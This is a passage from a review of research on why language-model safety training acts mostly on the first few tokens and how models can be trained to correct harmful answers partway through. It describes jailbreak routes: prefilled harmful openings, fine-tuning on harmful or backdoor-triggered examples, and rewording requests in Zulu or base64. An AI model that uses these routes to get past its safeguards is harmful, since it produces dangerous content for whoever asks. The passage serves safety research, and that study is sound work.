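To find out whether safety training had done this, the researchers compared each trained model with its base model one token at a time. They used harmful answers to the 330 requests, which they had obtained from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At each position, both models read the request and the harmful answer so far, and each produced its probabilities for the next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

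KL = Σ P_trained(*v*) × ln [P_trained(*v*) / P_base(*v*)],

where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is zero when the models agree exactly. If there were only two possible tokens, and the trained model gave the first a probability of 0.9 where the base model gave it 0.1, the divergence would be about 1.76. For both Llama and Gemma, it was much higher in the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model's predictions were close to those of a model that had never had safety training.

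Qi and colleagues also tested the trained models with harmful prefixes of different lengths, because the divergence does not show what a model will write. With no prefix, Llama almost never gave a harmful answer. The rate rose to 42.1% with a prefix of 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40.

Most of the rise comes within the first five tokens, and the curve is almost flat after 20. A plain race model predicts few escapes at a depth of 5, when most of the answer is still to come, and more as less of the answer remains. An early jump followed by a plateau looks more like a stop process that often fails to start once the opening has gone wrong. But the plateau is also a problem for a strict version of the view, because 43% of the answers did not get the top grade for harm even after 40 harmful tokens. Some of these may still have been partly harmful, since they include any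 answers graded 4.

### Protecting the first few tokens

If a model's safety depends on its opening words, fine-tuning (further training on new examples) that changes those words should remove that safety. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 100 harmful examples and tested it after every few training updates. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens.

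The researchers then designed a form of fine-tuning that holds the opening in place. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes up the probability of every token in the examples. Their version multiplies the push at token *t* by a weight:

*w*(*t*) = 2 / (1 + e^(−β(*t*) × [ln P_old − ln P_new])).

P_old is the probability that the original safe model gave the token, P_new is its probability now, and β(*t*) sets the strength of the restraint. The weight starts at 1, when the two probabilities are equal, and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was. If fine-tuning has made a token ten times as likely, the weight is about 0.02 when β is 2, 0.48 when β is 0.5, and 0.89 when β is 0.1. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The examples could still teach the model new content, but they had little power to push the second to fifth tokens far above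 their old probabilities.

The table gives the share of harmful answers from Llama after each kind of fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning examples | Ordinary fine-tuning | Protected opening |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| A persona that always obeys | 79.5% | 8.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a hidden trigger, tested with the trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% |
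| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% |

The last three rows are harmless tasks, and ordinary fine-tuning on them also weakened the model's safety. Protecting the opening reduced task performance only slightly. Llama's score fell from 51.7 to 50.1 on the summaries and from 99.1 to 98.5 on the queries, but it fell further on mathematics, from 41.7 to 37.4. Gemma's mathematics score did not fall.

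This experiment is the best argument for the view because the researchers changed how they treated the opening and measured the effect. Restraining the first five tokens preserved most of the model's safety, even though the rest of the answer was nearly free to change. But the model wrote its own opening in these tests, so they show that a model that still begins with a refusal usually keeps refusing, but not what it would do after a harmful prefix.

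### Why training might act mainly on the start

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the text models are trained on. People who write example answers do not naturally write one that begins with harmful instructions and then breaks off into a refusal. Reinforcement learning rewards a model only for text it has produced itself. Once the model opens almost every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so nothing penalises what would have followed one.

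This gap is easy to miss because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training reduces the probability of the first harmful token to zero, the whole harmful answer has a probability of zero, even if the rest would be certain to follow that token. The model will then look safe in ordinary tests, but anyone who supplies the first token will get the rest of the answer.

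Another explanation concerns gradients. A token's gradient is the change in the model's weights that would most quickly make that token more likely, and its size determines how much the model learns from the token. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* that gradients are stronger at the start of an answer, because early tokens affect the prediction of everything after them, while the signal for a late token is diluted by passing through a longer context. They found the same pattern as Qi and colleagues in the newer Llama-3.1-8B, with a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and about 0.5 at later ones.

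Their more detailed evidence for incomplete learning is mixed. They counted "base-favoured" tokens, to which the base model gives a higher probability than the trained model does. After harmful text there were about 45 at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 after harmless text. But some base-favoured tokens must exist wherever the two models differ, because each model's probabilities add up to one. Most of the tokens they counted were punctuation, formatting and common words. They also compared a base model from one Llama release with a trained model from another, so safety training may not account for all the differences.

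When Bach and colleagues suppressed these tokens by lowering their scores at every step, harmful answers after a four-token harmful prefix fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The adjustment also raised the divergence to between 6 and 10, far above anything the original safety training had produced. The result is good evidence that changing later tokens can make a model safer, but weaker evidence about why the original training left them unchanged.

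Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a more exact account in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Autoregressive consistency is their name for the tendency of a model that writes one token at a time to continue whatever it has begun. Formally, a model is consistent in this sense on a set of texts if, for any small number ε, there is a point in each text after which the model always gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε. Even a base model can predict the rest of a refusal fairly well after "I cannot", so training has little left to correct. Training raises the correct token's score in proportion to one minus its current probability, which is 0.9 for a token with a probability of 10% and 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%.

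Lyu and colleagues prove from this assumption that the gradients at late positions are at most a constant times √(2ε). When ε is 0.01, √(2ε) is about 0.14. The bound holds for training on example refusals and for training on pairs of good and bad answers. They also show that the late gradients stay small through a limited number of small updates, so the finished model's late predictions remain close to the base model's.

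Real text is much less predictable than the theorem assumes. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful requests, each with a prepared refusal and harmful answer, and measured the probability that two base Llama models gave to each next token. For both kinds of answer, the probability rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at roughly 0.5. If ε is 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1 and the bound no longer guarantees that late gradients are small, so they describe the measurements as support for a softer version of their assumption. An average of 0.5 could also come from many nearly certain tokens and a few open choices, so the effect may well be real even though the theorem does not establish its size.

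Consistency would also explain why a harmful prefix is so effective. Harmful answers, like refusals, became easier for the base models to predict once they had begun. If safety training barely changes predictions late in an answer, the trained model keeps that tendency.

### Early commitment in reasoning models

In models that reason before they answer, the first words that might matter come before a depth of zero.

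Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, looked for the moment at which such models go wrong on harmful requests. They compared three small reasoning models, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary chat models from the same families. They used the chat models' hidden states to extract a set of directions associated with refusing. To check that these directions also mattered in the reasoning models, they added them to the hidden states of the 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, which cut harmful answers on one benchmark from 45% to 21%. Subtracting them raised the figure to 75%.

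They then measured how strongly the hidden states pointed in these directions at each token. While the models were reading a harmful request, the signal in the reasoning models partly matched that in the chat models. At the first token of the output, it stayed high in the chat models but dropped sharply in the reasoning models. The gap widened at this point in all three pairs, by 189%, 100% and 20% on a measure scaled to the strength of the signals.

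When Yang and colleagues made the models' reasoning begin with the word "Safety", unsafe answers on the StrongReject benchmark fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7-billion-parameter one. An eight-token sentence about thinking of safety first reduced them less, to 10.5% and 24.6%. The researchers also trained an artificial token, a list of numbers that corresponds to no word. At the start of the reasoning, this token reduced unsafe answers to 2.2% and 4.8%. A token trained in the same way but placed before the user's request left them at 41.9% and 64.9%, no better than using no token. However, placing the token at the start of the reasoning also raised the smaller model's false alarms on questions that only sound dangerous from 13.2% to 37.2%.

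These experiments measured harm directly, but Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, studied only harmless tasks, such as multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems, search queries and the choice of a software tool. They interrupted a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer at once, to track how its answer changed. Across all models and tasks, about half of the reasoning tokens came after the last change of answer. In Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after its final change.

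How early a model settles on an answer depends heavily on the task. Qwen3-4B kept the same answer from beginning to end in 97.7% of the tool choices and 58.6% of the multiple-choice questions, but in only 19.4% of the mathematics problems. When the researchers filtered out brief changes that soon reversed, the mathematics figure rose only to 23.5%, so the reasoning did change the answer to most of those problems.

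The last change of answer can also be identified only in hindsight. Someone who adds up a column of figures and then checks it may find no mistake. All the checking then comes after the last change of answer, although it could have altered the result. Similarly, a model whose answer has settled might still change it if later reasoning turned up a problem. Datta and colleagues trained a small classifier on the hidden states to predict when the current answer would match the final one. Using it to cut the reasoning short saved about 500 tokens per question in Qwen3-4B and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. Most of the later reasoning was therefore unnecessary for getting these questions right. Their tasks did not include harmful requests, so the results do not show whether a model that has begun to help with one can still turn back.

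### An early tendency is not an inability to stop

The main objection to the view is that all this evidence describes what models tend to do after a particular kind of training. If nobody has trained a model to turn back, its failure to do so is weak evidence that it couldn't learn to.

Qi and colleagues ran the most direct test themselves. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and used them to make training examples. Half of the examples began with the refusal, and the other half switched abruptly to it after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They trained Llama on these, together with ordinary requests to preserve its other abilities. After this training, the rate of harmful answers fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with a 5-token prefix, from 51.5% to 2.9% with 10 tokens, from 56.1% to 3.4% with 20, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with 40.

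The harmful openings were the same before and after this training, so the opening alone cannot have determined the outcome. In the race model, the training did not change the go process's head start, but it made the stop process far more likely to start and finish in time.

The training did little damage to the model's other abilities. Llama's score on a general test of helpfulness slipped from 51.8 to 49.5, and its results in knowledge, mathematics and programming hardly changed. Divergence from the base model also grew at later tokens. As the researchers point out, divergence would rise just as much if the model had become more dangerous, so the evidence that it became safer is the fall in harmful answers. When the researchers used unusual settings for sampling tokens, the training reduced the rate of harmful answers on HEx-PHI from 54.9% to 11.3%.

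Recovery training works whichever explanation of shallow training is right, so its success does not show which cause matters more. It trains the model on harmful prefixes that it would otherwise never encounter, as Qi and colleagues' explanation requires. It also makes a refusal the correct continuation at a point where the model predicts more harmful text, which produces the large gradient that Lyu and colleagues' explanation requires.

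Bach and colleagues used a different kind of training on four newer models, teaching them to suppress tokens favoured by the base model after harmful text. Harmful answers after a harmful prefix fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% in Qwen-3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Scores on general benchmarks changed by little more than a point. The starting figures show that the weakness Anwar and colleagues described in 2024 was still severe in some open models a year later.

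What a model learns from recovery training depends partly on the length of the prefixes in its training examples. Lyu and colleagues repeated the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, training with 50-token prefixes. The model then gave harmful answers 3.8% of the time after a 25-token prefix and 20.9% of the time after a 100-token prefix. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 1.3% and 29.0%. Researchers have since developed other ways to train late correction, which the next section covers.

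Lyu and colleagues also found that a good opening does not guarantee a good answer. In a Llama model with only ordinary refusal training, 25 harmful tokens inserted in the middle of a refusal led to a harmful answer 76.6% of the time, against 75.3% when the tokens came at the very start, so the refusal that came first gave almost no protection. Recovery training with harmful openings reduced the mid-refusal rate to 18.4%, and training with harmful text in the middle of refusals reduced it to 2.7%. A model would rarely interrupt its own refusal in this way, so the result matters mostly when someone else can write part of the answer. Still, it suggests that the opening strongly influences the answer because the model tends to continue the most recent text, and that later text can have the same influence.

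Yang and colleagues found similar evidence in reasoning models. Most responses to harmful requests began with a word such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model went on to refuse. In the last layers of one model, those two words received nearly all the probability for the first token. The refusal signal in the 8-billion-parameter model also dropped at the start of its reasoning about harmless requests. The drop may therefore be partly due to how these models usually begin to reason, and some of them recover from it.

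The view is more convincing as practical advice than as a claim about what models can do. A refusal at the first token produces no harmful text, whereas a model that recovers after 40 tokens has already written 40 tokens of it. When a few words are enough to cause harm, only an early stop helps. Adding a single word at the start of the reasoning also takes far less compute than retraining a model.

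But protecting the opening words works only if the developer controls them. In the 2024 version of their paper, Qi and colleagues noted that anyone who runs an open model can choose its first words, and that Anthropic let programmers do the same with Claude. If someone else writes the opening, a model that can refuse only at its first token can no longer refuse.

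## The view that late correction can be trained

If a model can refuse partway through an answer, it matters less who wrote the opening. Qi and colleagues used recovery training to show that a small model can learn to do this. Supporters of late correction go further and argue that some harmful answers will always get started, whatever developers do to prevent them, so models should learn to correct those answers.

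Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* that people can phrase a harmful request in practically endless ways, while developers teach refusal with a fairly small set of examples, mostly in English. Other researchers had got past GPT-4's safety training by translating requests into Zulu or writing them in base64, a code that turns data into plain characters. GPT-4 had probably learned to read both from its general training text, but its safety training had not carried over to them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model may find it easier to recognise harm after writing some of the answer, because a useful answer has to contain the harmful content in some form, even if the request hides its purpose.

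Lyu and colleagues had to insert harmful text to make a model abandon its own refusal, but a fine-tuned model can abandon one without inserted text. Tian et al. (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, fine-tuned a small coding model on harmful examples and then gave it 110 harmful requests. When the model's initial probability of refusing was between 0.3 and 0.6, nine out of ten answers opened with a refusal and then gave harmful content, so protecting the opening words would not have helped with these answers.

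### Preferring an earlier turn

In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) built a training set called C2-Syn on the principles that correcting a harmful answer is better than leaving it, and that correcting it early is better than correcting it late. They started with 50,000 harmful requests, each with a complete harmful answer. They cut each answer at punctuation marks about 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of the way through, and at each cut added the first words of a correction, such as "However, I cannot provide". Llama2-Chat 7B then completed each correction and also wrote a safe answer to each request from scratch.

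Each request had six answers, with the safe answer ranked highest, the four corrected answers next, from earliest correction to latest, and the uncorrected harmful answer last. Six answers make 15 pairs, so the set contains 750,000 pairs with a known preference. Nobody had to rank them by hand, though three annotators checked 200 of the corrections and accepted 98%.

Xu and colleagues used the pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, training reduces

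loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(P_new(A) / P_old(A)) − ln(P_new(B) / P_old(B))]),

where P_old is an answer's probability before training, P_new is its probability now, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). The constant β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes A about 150 times more likely and B about 150 times less likely, the loss falls to 0.31.

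This formula suits late correction because any opening that two answers share cancels out. If their first 40 tokens are the same, those tokens contribute equally to both ratios. When one answer then turns away and the other carries on, the pair trains the model only on what to do from token 41. Five of the 15 pairs for each request compare the safe answer with something worse, so they mainly train the opening. The other ten train a turn partway through: four at the first cut, three at the second, two at the third and one at the fourth.

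To measure the effect of training, the researchers supplied the first 10 to 80 tokens of a harmful answer and counted how often the model corrected itself within the next 32 tokens. Llama2-Chat's average rose from 61.6% to 83.5%. Qwen2 7B, another small model, rose only from 85.5% to 86.9%, perhaps because it had less to learn or because Llama had generated the corrections.

Llama2-Chat learned from corrections it had largely written itself. It could already complete a good correction when given the first few words, so the training probably taught it to start one unprompted. In race-model terms, this would reduce trigger failures.

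The training helped more against some jailbreaks than others. It cut one automated method's success rate against Llama2-Chat from 71% to 39%, but another's only from 54% to 52%. Most scores on general benchmarks hardly changed, although Qwen2's score for multi-turn conversation fell from 8.41 to 7.95.

C2-Syn contains four possible turning points per harmful answer. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) describes denser training, which teaches the model to switch to a refusal at every position in the harmful answer. The rationale is that a single switch per example may not teach a model to recognise harm reliably wherever it appears.

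### Starting the answer again

A model that stops partway through a harmful answer still leaves the harmful text in place. Zhang and colleagues added a reset token to the vocabulary, which a model can write at any point to withdraw its answer so far. The model then writes a new answer, and the software shows the user only the text after the reset. The withdrawn text stays in the model's input while it writes the new answer, which may help it avoid repeating the mistake.

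The training had two stages. For the first, the researchers took requests that had both a safe and a harmful answer, and used Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 2 to find an opening stretch of the harmful answer that was already recognisably unsafe. A shorter stretch might give the model nothing to recognise, while a longer one would teach it to wait. The model then learned by reducing

loss = −ln P(reset, safe answer | request, harmful prefix) − ln P(safe answer | request).

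The first term rewards a reset after a harmful prefix, and the second rewards answering safely from the start. Neither makes the harmful prefix more likely, because the prefix appears only as input.

The second stage used DPO with two kinds of preference pair. The first kind ranked a harmful prefix followed by a reset and a safe answer above the complete harmful answer. The second kind, meant to discourage needless resets, ranked a complete safe answer above one that started safely, reset for no reason and turned harmful.

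Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B in this way and tested them on 1,033 harmful requests. The baseline models went through both training stages on the same data, but without resets.

| Model | Training | Unsafe answers | Answers with a reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Baseline | 5.2% | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Reset examples only | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | Reset examples and preference pairs | 1.5% | 49.9% |
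| Gemma-2-2B | Baseline | 10.8% | none |
| Gemma-2-2B | Reset examples only | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Reset examples and preference pairs | 6.1% | 60.6% |

The models almost never reset after training on examples alone, but did so in half or more of their answers after the preference training. Llama Guard 2 both selected the training prefixes and graded the results, so the models may have learned some of the classifier's quirks as well as how to recognise harm.

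Llama reset about ten times as often as the baseline gave an unsafe answer, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these resets were false alarms. The preference pairs may be partly responsible. In every training pair that included a needless reset, the new answer was harmful, so nothing directly discouraged the model from replacing one safe answer with another. Zhang and colleagues mention pairs that would have discouraged this but did not try them. The models almost never reset in the other tests, so the false alarms were largely confined to harmful requests.

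Resets take time, because the user waits while the model writes text that the software will discard. On the harmful requests, Llama's users would have waited about one extra second for the first useful word, and the system's useful output per second fell by about 12%. The researchers then adjusted the reset token's logit bias, a number that the software adds to the token's score before computing probabilities. A bias of −5 multiplies the token's odds by about 0.007. This removed most of the delay and left safety at a similar level, so the model must usually have given the reset token a very high probability when it reset.

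With a bias of −20, which should suppress nearly all resets, the unsafe rate doubled. That implies a rate of about 3%, still below the baseline's 5.2%, so some of the improvement apparently came from the training itself rather than the resets.

The advantage of resetting grew when the software drew tokens at random instead of always taking the most probable one. The baseline Llama's unsafe rate rose from 5.2% to 14.4%, while the resetting model's rose only from 1.5% to 2.8%. When the researchers drew ten answers to each request, the baseline gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of requests, compared with 16% for the resetting model. Random sampling probably leads models to start more harmful answers, which only the resetting model had learned to withdraw.

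Resetting also worked well after a prefilled agreeable opening. Llama reset in 98.9% of these answers, and its unsafe rate fell from 85.0% to 2.6%. But Gemma reset in only 23.5% of answers when tested against an automated method that produces long, natural-looking jailbreaks, and it gave unsafe answers to 60% of requests. Most of those failures look like trigger failures. Zhang and colleagues suspect that these requests were too unlike the training data, and conclude that none of their models is close to adequately robust.

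### Withdrawing only the harmful part

If a model has written several pages of good code and then one offensive comment, a complete restart needlessly discards the code. In *BSAFE*, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to go back to the start of the harmful passage and keep everything before it. The model writes a token that signals a correction, repeats the harmful passage to mark what should be removed, writes a second token and then writes a replacement. Each type of harm can have its own pair of tokens, so a developer could relax the rule on medical advice for a medical researcher without affecting the rule on hate speech.

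Sel and colleagues tested this on 100 answers that began helpfully and then turned harmful partway through. Gemma2 9B continued harmfully in 52% of cases with ordinary instruction training, 45% with a method the researchers call "reset" and attribute to Qi and colleagues, and 9% with BSAFE. The comparison gives BSAFE an advantage, because its training data also contained helpful answers that turned harmful partway through. It also doesn't show whether a partial correction works better than Zhang and colleagues' reset token, because Qi and colleagues trained models to switch to a refusal without deleting anything.

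In a second experiment, Sel and colleagues fine-tuned the BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples in two ways. One restrained changes to the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues had done. The other held the model to its original behaviour at any position where it had given the correction tokens a combined probability above 1%. Both kept the model fairly safe when it wrote its own opening, with unsafe answers to 5.3% and 3.3% of the HEx-PHI requests, respectively. When the researchers supplied a harmful opening, the rates were 80.3% and 7.7%, so protecting the first tokens preserved the refusal at the start but not the ability to recover later.

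A model that corrects itself must also settle how far back to go. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) examined a similar question in mathematics. It cut failed attempts by a small reasoning model at ten evenly spaced points and let the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the attempts plotted in the paper, the model often recovered from the early cuts, but its success rate dropped sharply partway through and stayed low afterwards. Apparently, a wrong step can spoil what follows even before the answer is visibly wrong. If harmful answers behave the same way, deleting only the offensive sentence may leave text that leads the model back to it. A complete restart avoids this risk but discards more good text.

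### Learning from the model's own mistakes

Repeating a harmful passage to delete it is slow. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) replaced the repetition with a command to go back a stated number of tokens. If the last 12 tokens are harmful, the model writes a token for the type of harm and another meaning "go back 12", then continues from the earlier point. The software removes the 12 tokens from the user's view, but they stay in the model's input. Each correction took about 73 fewer tokens on average than with BSAFE, which saves roughly three seconds at typical server speeds.

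They also changed the training examples. Another model had written the questions and answers in BSAFE, which appears to have lowered the quality of ordinary answers. A model trained on BSAFE won only 28.2% of comparisons against a normally trained model, as judged by Gemini 2.0. For the new examples, the researchers took good answers from the model they were about to train and inserted harmful passages where they fitted the context, so they knew exactly how much to delete and how the answer should continue. With these examples, the win rate rose to 49.4%.

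Examples of this kind still teach a model to correct mistakes that someone else planted. The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and a second language model, the critic, determined the reward by checking them for harm.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe answer without retracting anything | +1 |
| Wrote harmful text and left it in place | −1 |
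| Retracted harmful text and continued safely and usefully | +1 |
| Retracted harmful text but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Retracted harmless text | −0.5 |

These numbers set a threshold for retracting. Suppose that a passage is harmful with probability *h*, that a retraction would lead to a good continuation, and that the rest of the answer would be safe either way. The average reward is then *h* − 0.5(1 − *h*) for retracting and (1 − *h*) − *h* for carrying on. Retracting is therefore better if *h* is above 3/7 (about 43%). If the penalty for leaving harmful text in place were −5 instead of −1, the threshold would drop to 20% and the model would learn to retract more harmless text.

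Sel and colleagues trained five small Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. In one test, they inserted harmful text in the middle of an answer, and in another they only made harmful requests. The table gives the range of unsafe rates across the five models.

| Training | Harmful text in mid-answer | Ordinary harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction training only | 68–81% | 24–28% |
| Reinforcement learning without retraction | 61–72% | 22–25% |
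| Retraction examples | 3–6% | 14–17% |
| Retraction examples and reinforcement learning | 3–7% | 1–2% |

The examples account for all of the improvement on the mid-answer test, which closely resembles them. Reinforcement learning produced the improvement on ordinary requests, where the model had to catch its own mistakes.

Sel and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may also have taught the models to avoid harmful text in the first place, but their next experiment gives this only limited support. When they tested one model on ordinary requests, its unsafe rate was 1% with retraction, 7% when they blocked retraction only in the middle of answers, and 18% when they blocked it everywhere. Reinforcement learning without retraction gave a rate of 22%, which is not much higher. The model still began many harmful answers and relied on being able to withdraw them. The rewards did not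 discourage this, because a successful correction earned as much as an answer that was safe throughout.

The method was less sensitive to the critic's quality. With a critic that was right 82% of the time instead of about 98%, the unsafe rate on ordinary requests was 2–4%. Scores on tests of general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed, but these tests give little indication of how often a model would retract harmless text in conversation.

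Similar methods apply to the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-ReSET* that fixed examples cover only a narrow part of the mistakes a model can make, and that these mistakes change as training proceeds. In their method, a monitor labels each token of the model's reasoning during training. If it marks two tokens in a row as unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning just after the first unsafe token and stores the part before the cut. The model later continues from the stored text and earns a reward if its final answer is safe. The store has a fixed size and discards its oldest entries first, so the model practises on mistakes it has made recently.

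Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, used flawed reasoning from other models instead. They first had four reasoning models continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, and the average share of safe answers fell from 58% to 37%. During training, they gave the models unsafe reasoning for some harmful requests and overcautious reasoning for some harmless ones, and rewarded only good final answers. To earn the reward, a model had to abandon the reasoning it had been given.

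Reinforcement learning with the flawed openings raised average safety scores by 12.3% on direct harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks, compared with the same training without them. Helpfulness on harmless requests that only sound dangerous rose by 7.8%. Most safety training makes models refuse harmless requests more often, but these models had also practised reversing unnecessary refusals.

### Making harmful text less likely throughout

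A model may also become safer late in an answer without training on examples of correction. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used ordinary DPO pairs of complete safe and harmful answers but presented the easier pairs first. They counted a pair as easy if the untrained model's answer was closer in meaning to the safe answer than to the harmful one. They trained in three stages of increasing difficulty and introduced the harder pairs within each stage gradually. After each stage, the current model became the new P_old in the DPO formula, so the next stage measured change from that model.

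They tested three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters from which someone had removed the original safety training. To see how far the new training reached, they took 200 harmful answers and measured suppression at each token:

suppression = ln P_before(token) − ln P_after(token),

where the two probabilities come from the model before and after training. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after the staged version. A suppression of 3.3 makes a token about 27 times less likely, and a suppression of 9.0 makes it about 8,000 times less likely.

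Suppressing particular tokens doesn't guarantee that the model will turn away from a harmful answer, since it could write different harmful words instead. The tests with a prefilled harmful opening are better evidence. The staged training reduced unsafe answers from 60.0% to 23.5% in Qwen3-8B, from 41.6% to 29.1% in Llama-3-8B and from 34.2% to 15.3% in Yi-1.5-9B. Refusals of harmless requests stayed at or near zero.

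Ordering the pairs by difficulty and updating the reference point, P_old, both seem to matter. In Qwen3-8B, the full method had an unsafe rate of 23.5%. The rate was 44.6% when harder pairs were introduced gradually but P_old stayed fixed, and 43.0% when P_old was updated between stages but the pairs were shuffled within each stage. Nearly a quarter of Qwen's answers remained unsafe even with the full method, so this training is better seen as a complement to explicit practice at recovering than as a replacement.

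### Models that write in several passes

Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks instead of writing from left to right. At each step, they predict a token for every blank at once and fix some of the predictions, until the row is full. In the standard method, the model never changes a token it has fixed, so it can't correct an earlier mistake, even though it considers the whole answer at every step.

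Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, found that two such models, LLaDA and Dream, also settle whether to refuse early. Refusal words such as "sorry" mostly became the leading prediction within the first 8% of steps. The researchers also made the models keep a refusal word if it was the leading prediction at a chosen step. This helped in the first few steps but made little difference after the eighth.

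A word's position still mattered, but less than in a model that writes from left to right. The safety-trained LLaDA normally gave unsafe answers to 1.3% of harmful requests. Fixing an agreeable phrase at the start of the answer before generation began raised this to 93.9%. Placing the same phrase three quarters of the way through raised it to 29.7%, even though the model had not yet written any of the words before it.

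Failed refusals in these models look much like lost races, because the tendency to refuse often faded before it could affect the text. A refusal word was the leading prediction at some point in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe answers, but the model committed to one in only 4.1% of them. The refusal signal lasted an average of 21 steps before the model committed to a word in its safe answers, compared with 7 steps in its unsafe ones.

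Wang and colleagues therefore changed the software to lock a refusal word in place once the signal had stayed strong for three steps. On a set of disguised harmful requests, Dream's unsafe rate fell from 26.5% to 12.8%. LLaDA's fell from 40.5% to 34.0% on the same set but rose from 1.3% to 1.6% on one set of plain requests. The method prevents a refusal from fading, so it is a form of early intervention and gives little support to the case for late correction.

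To revise an answer, a diffusion model must be able to turn fixed tokens back into blanks. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a system that does this once, after the model has written its first block of text. If a small classifier labels the text unsafe based on the model's hidden states, the system blanks out part of it for the model to fill in again. The removed words no longer influence the rest of the answer, whereas a left-to-right model that retracts text usually keeps it as input.

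Results so far are modest. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) tested a method that can blank out a limited number of tokens while the model continues toxic text. It lowered LLaDA's unsafe rate from 38.6% to 29.4%. A competing method lowered the rate to 22.4%, but its text was far less natural, with a perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable text is) of 225, compared with 42 for the first method. The test answers were only 32 tokens long, so they show little about how well either method would correct a long answer.

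### When someone has already read the text

The main practical objection to late correction is that it may come after the point of no return, when someone has already read or used the text. Some methods are more exposed to this problem than others. C2-Syn's corrections leave the harmful opening in place, and so does *SafeRI* (2026), which trains models that handle both images and text to break off just before the first clearly risky token. *SafeRI* calls this intervention "causal but not retroactive" because it can change only what the model writes next. If the warning comes a few tokens late, those tokens stay in the answer.

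Resets and retractions remove harmful text, but a user may read it first. Supporters reply that the software can hold the newest tokens in a small buffer and display them slightly late. The buffer has to cover the time from the first harmful token to the end of the retraction command. A short buffer may be enough for Sel and colleagues' method if the model detects the harm quickly. A complete restart is harder to hide because it can withdraw an answer of any length, and the user may already have read the first page.

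The reply also depends on the provider controlling what the user sees. *A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Mitigation with Red Flag Tokens* (2025) states this assumption explicitly. In that method, the model adds a special token when its text becomes harmful, and the provider checks for the token before passing the answer on. The paper excludes people who run the model on their own computers, since they can use the harmful text even if the model flags it. The same limit applies to any correction that depends on a buffer. Training a model to turn away early still reduces the harmful text these users get, because the model doesn't write the rest of the answer.

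## The view that the model knows but is not prompted to stop

On this view, a model partway through a harmful answer already "knows" that the text is harmful, but does not stop. "Knows" here means only that the model's hidden states differ between harmful and harmless text, and implies nothing about awareness. If the view is right, late correction would need less training, because developers would only need a cue that makes the model act on this information, rather than having to teach it to recognize harm at every point in an answer.

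In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a difference in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of harmful answers and of harmless ones, and called the difference between the two averages the harmfulness direction. They found a refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful answers. They measured how strongly the hidden states pointed in each direction during successful jailbreaks. One jailbreak rewords a request until it seems innocent. The hidden states looked harmless at the end of such a request, but once the model was writing the answer, they looked much as they do in any other harmful answer. The harmfulness signal was weaker when the jailbreak hid the request in computer code.

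The refusal signal also recovered during these answers, but Chua and colleagues interpret the recovery as too late to change their course. Bach and colleagues saw a similar delay in the text of answers. They gave Qwen-3-8B harmful prefixes for 384 requests, and 145 of the answers openly discussed safety. Of those, 136 were still harmful, typically because the discussion came after the harmful content. Both results look more like a stop process that starts but loses the race than one that never starts.

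### Marking a new turn partway through

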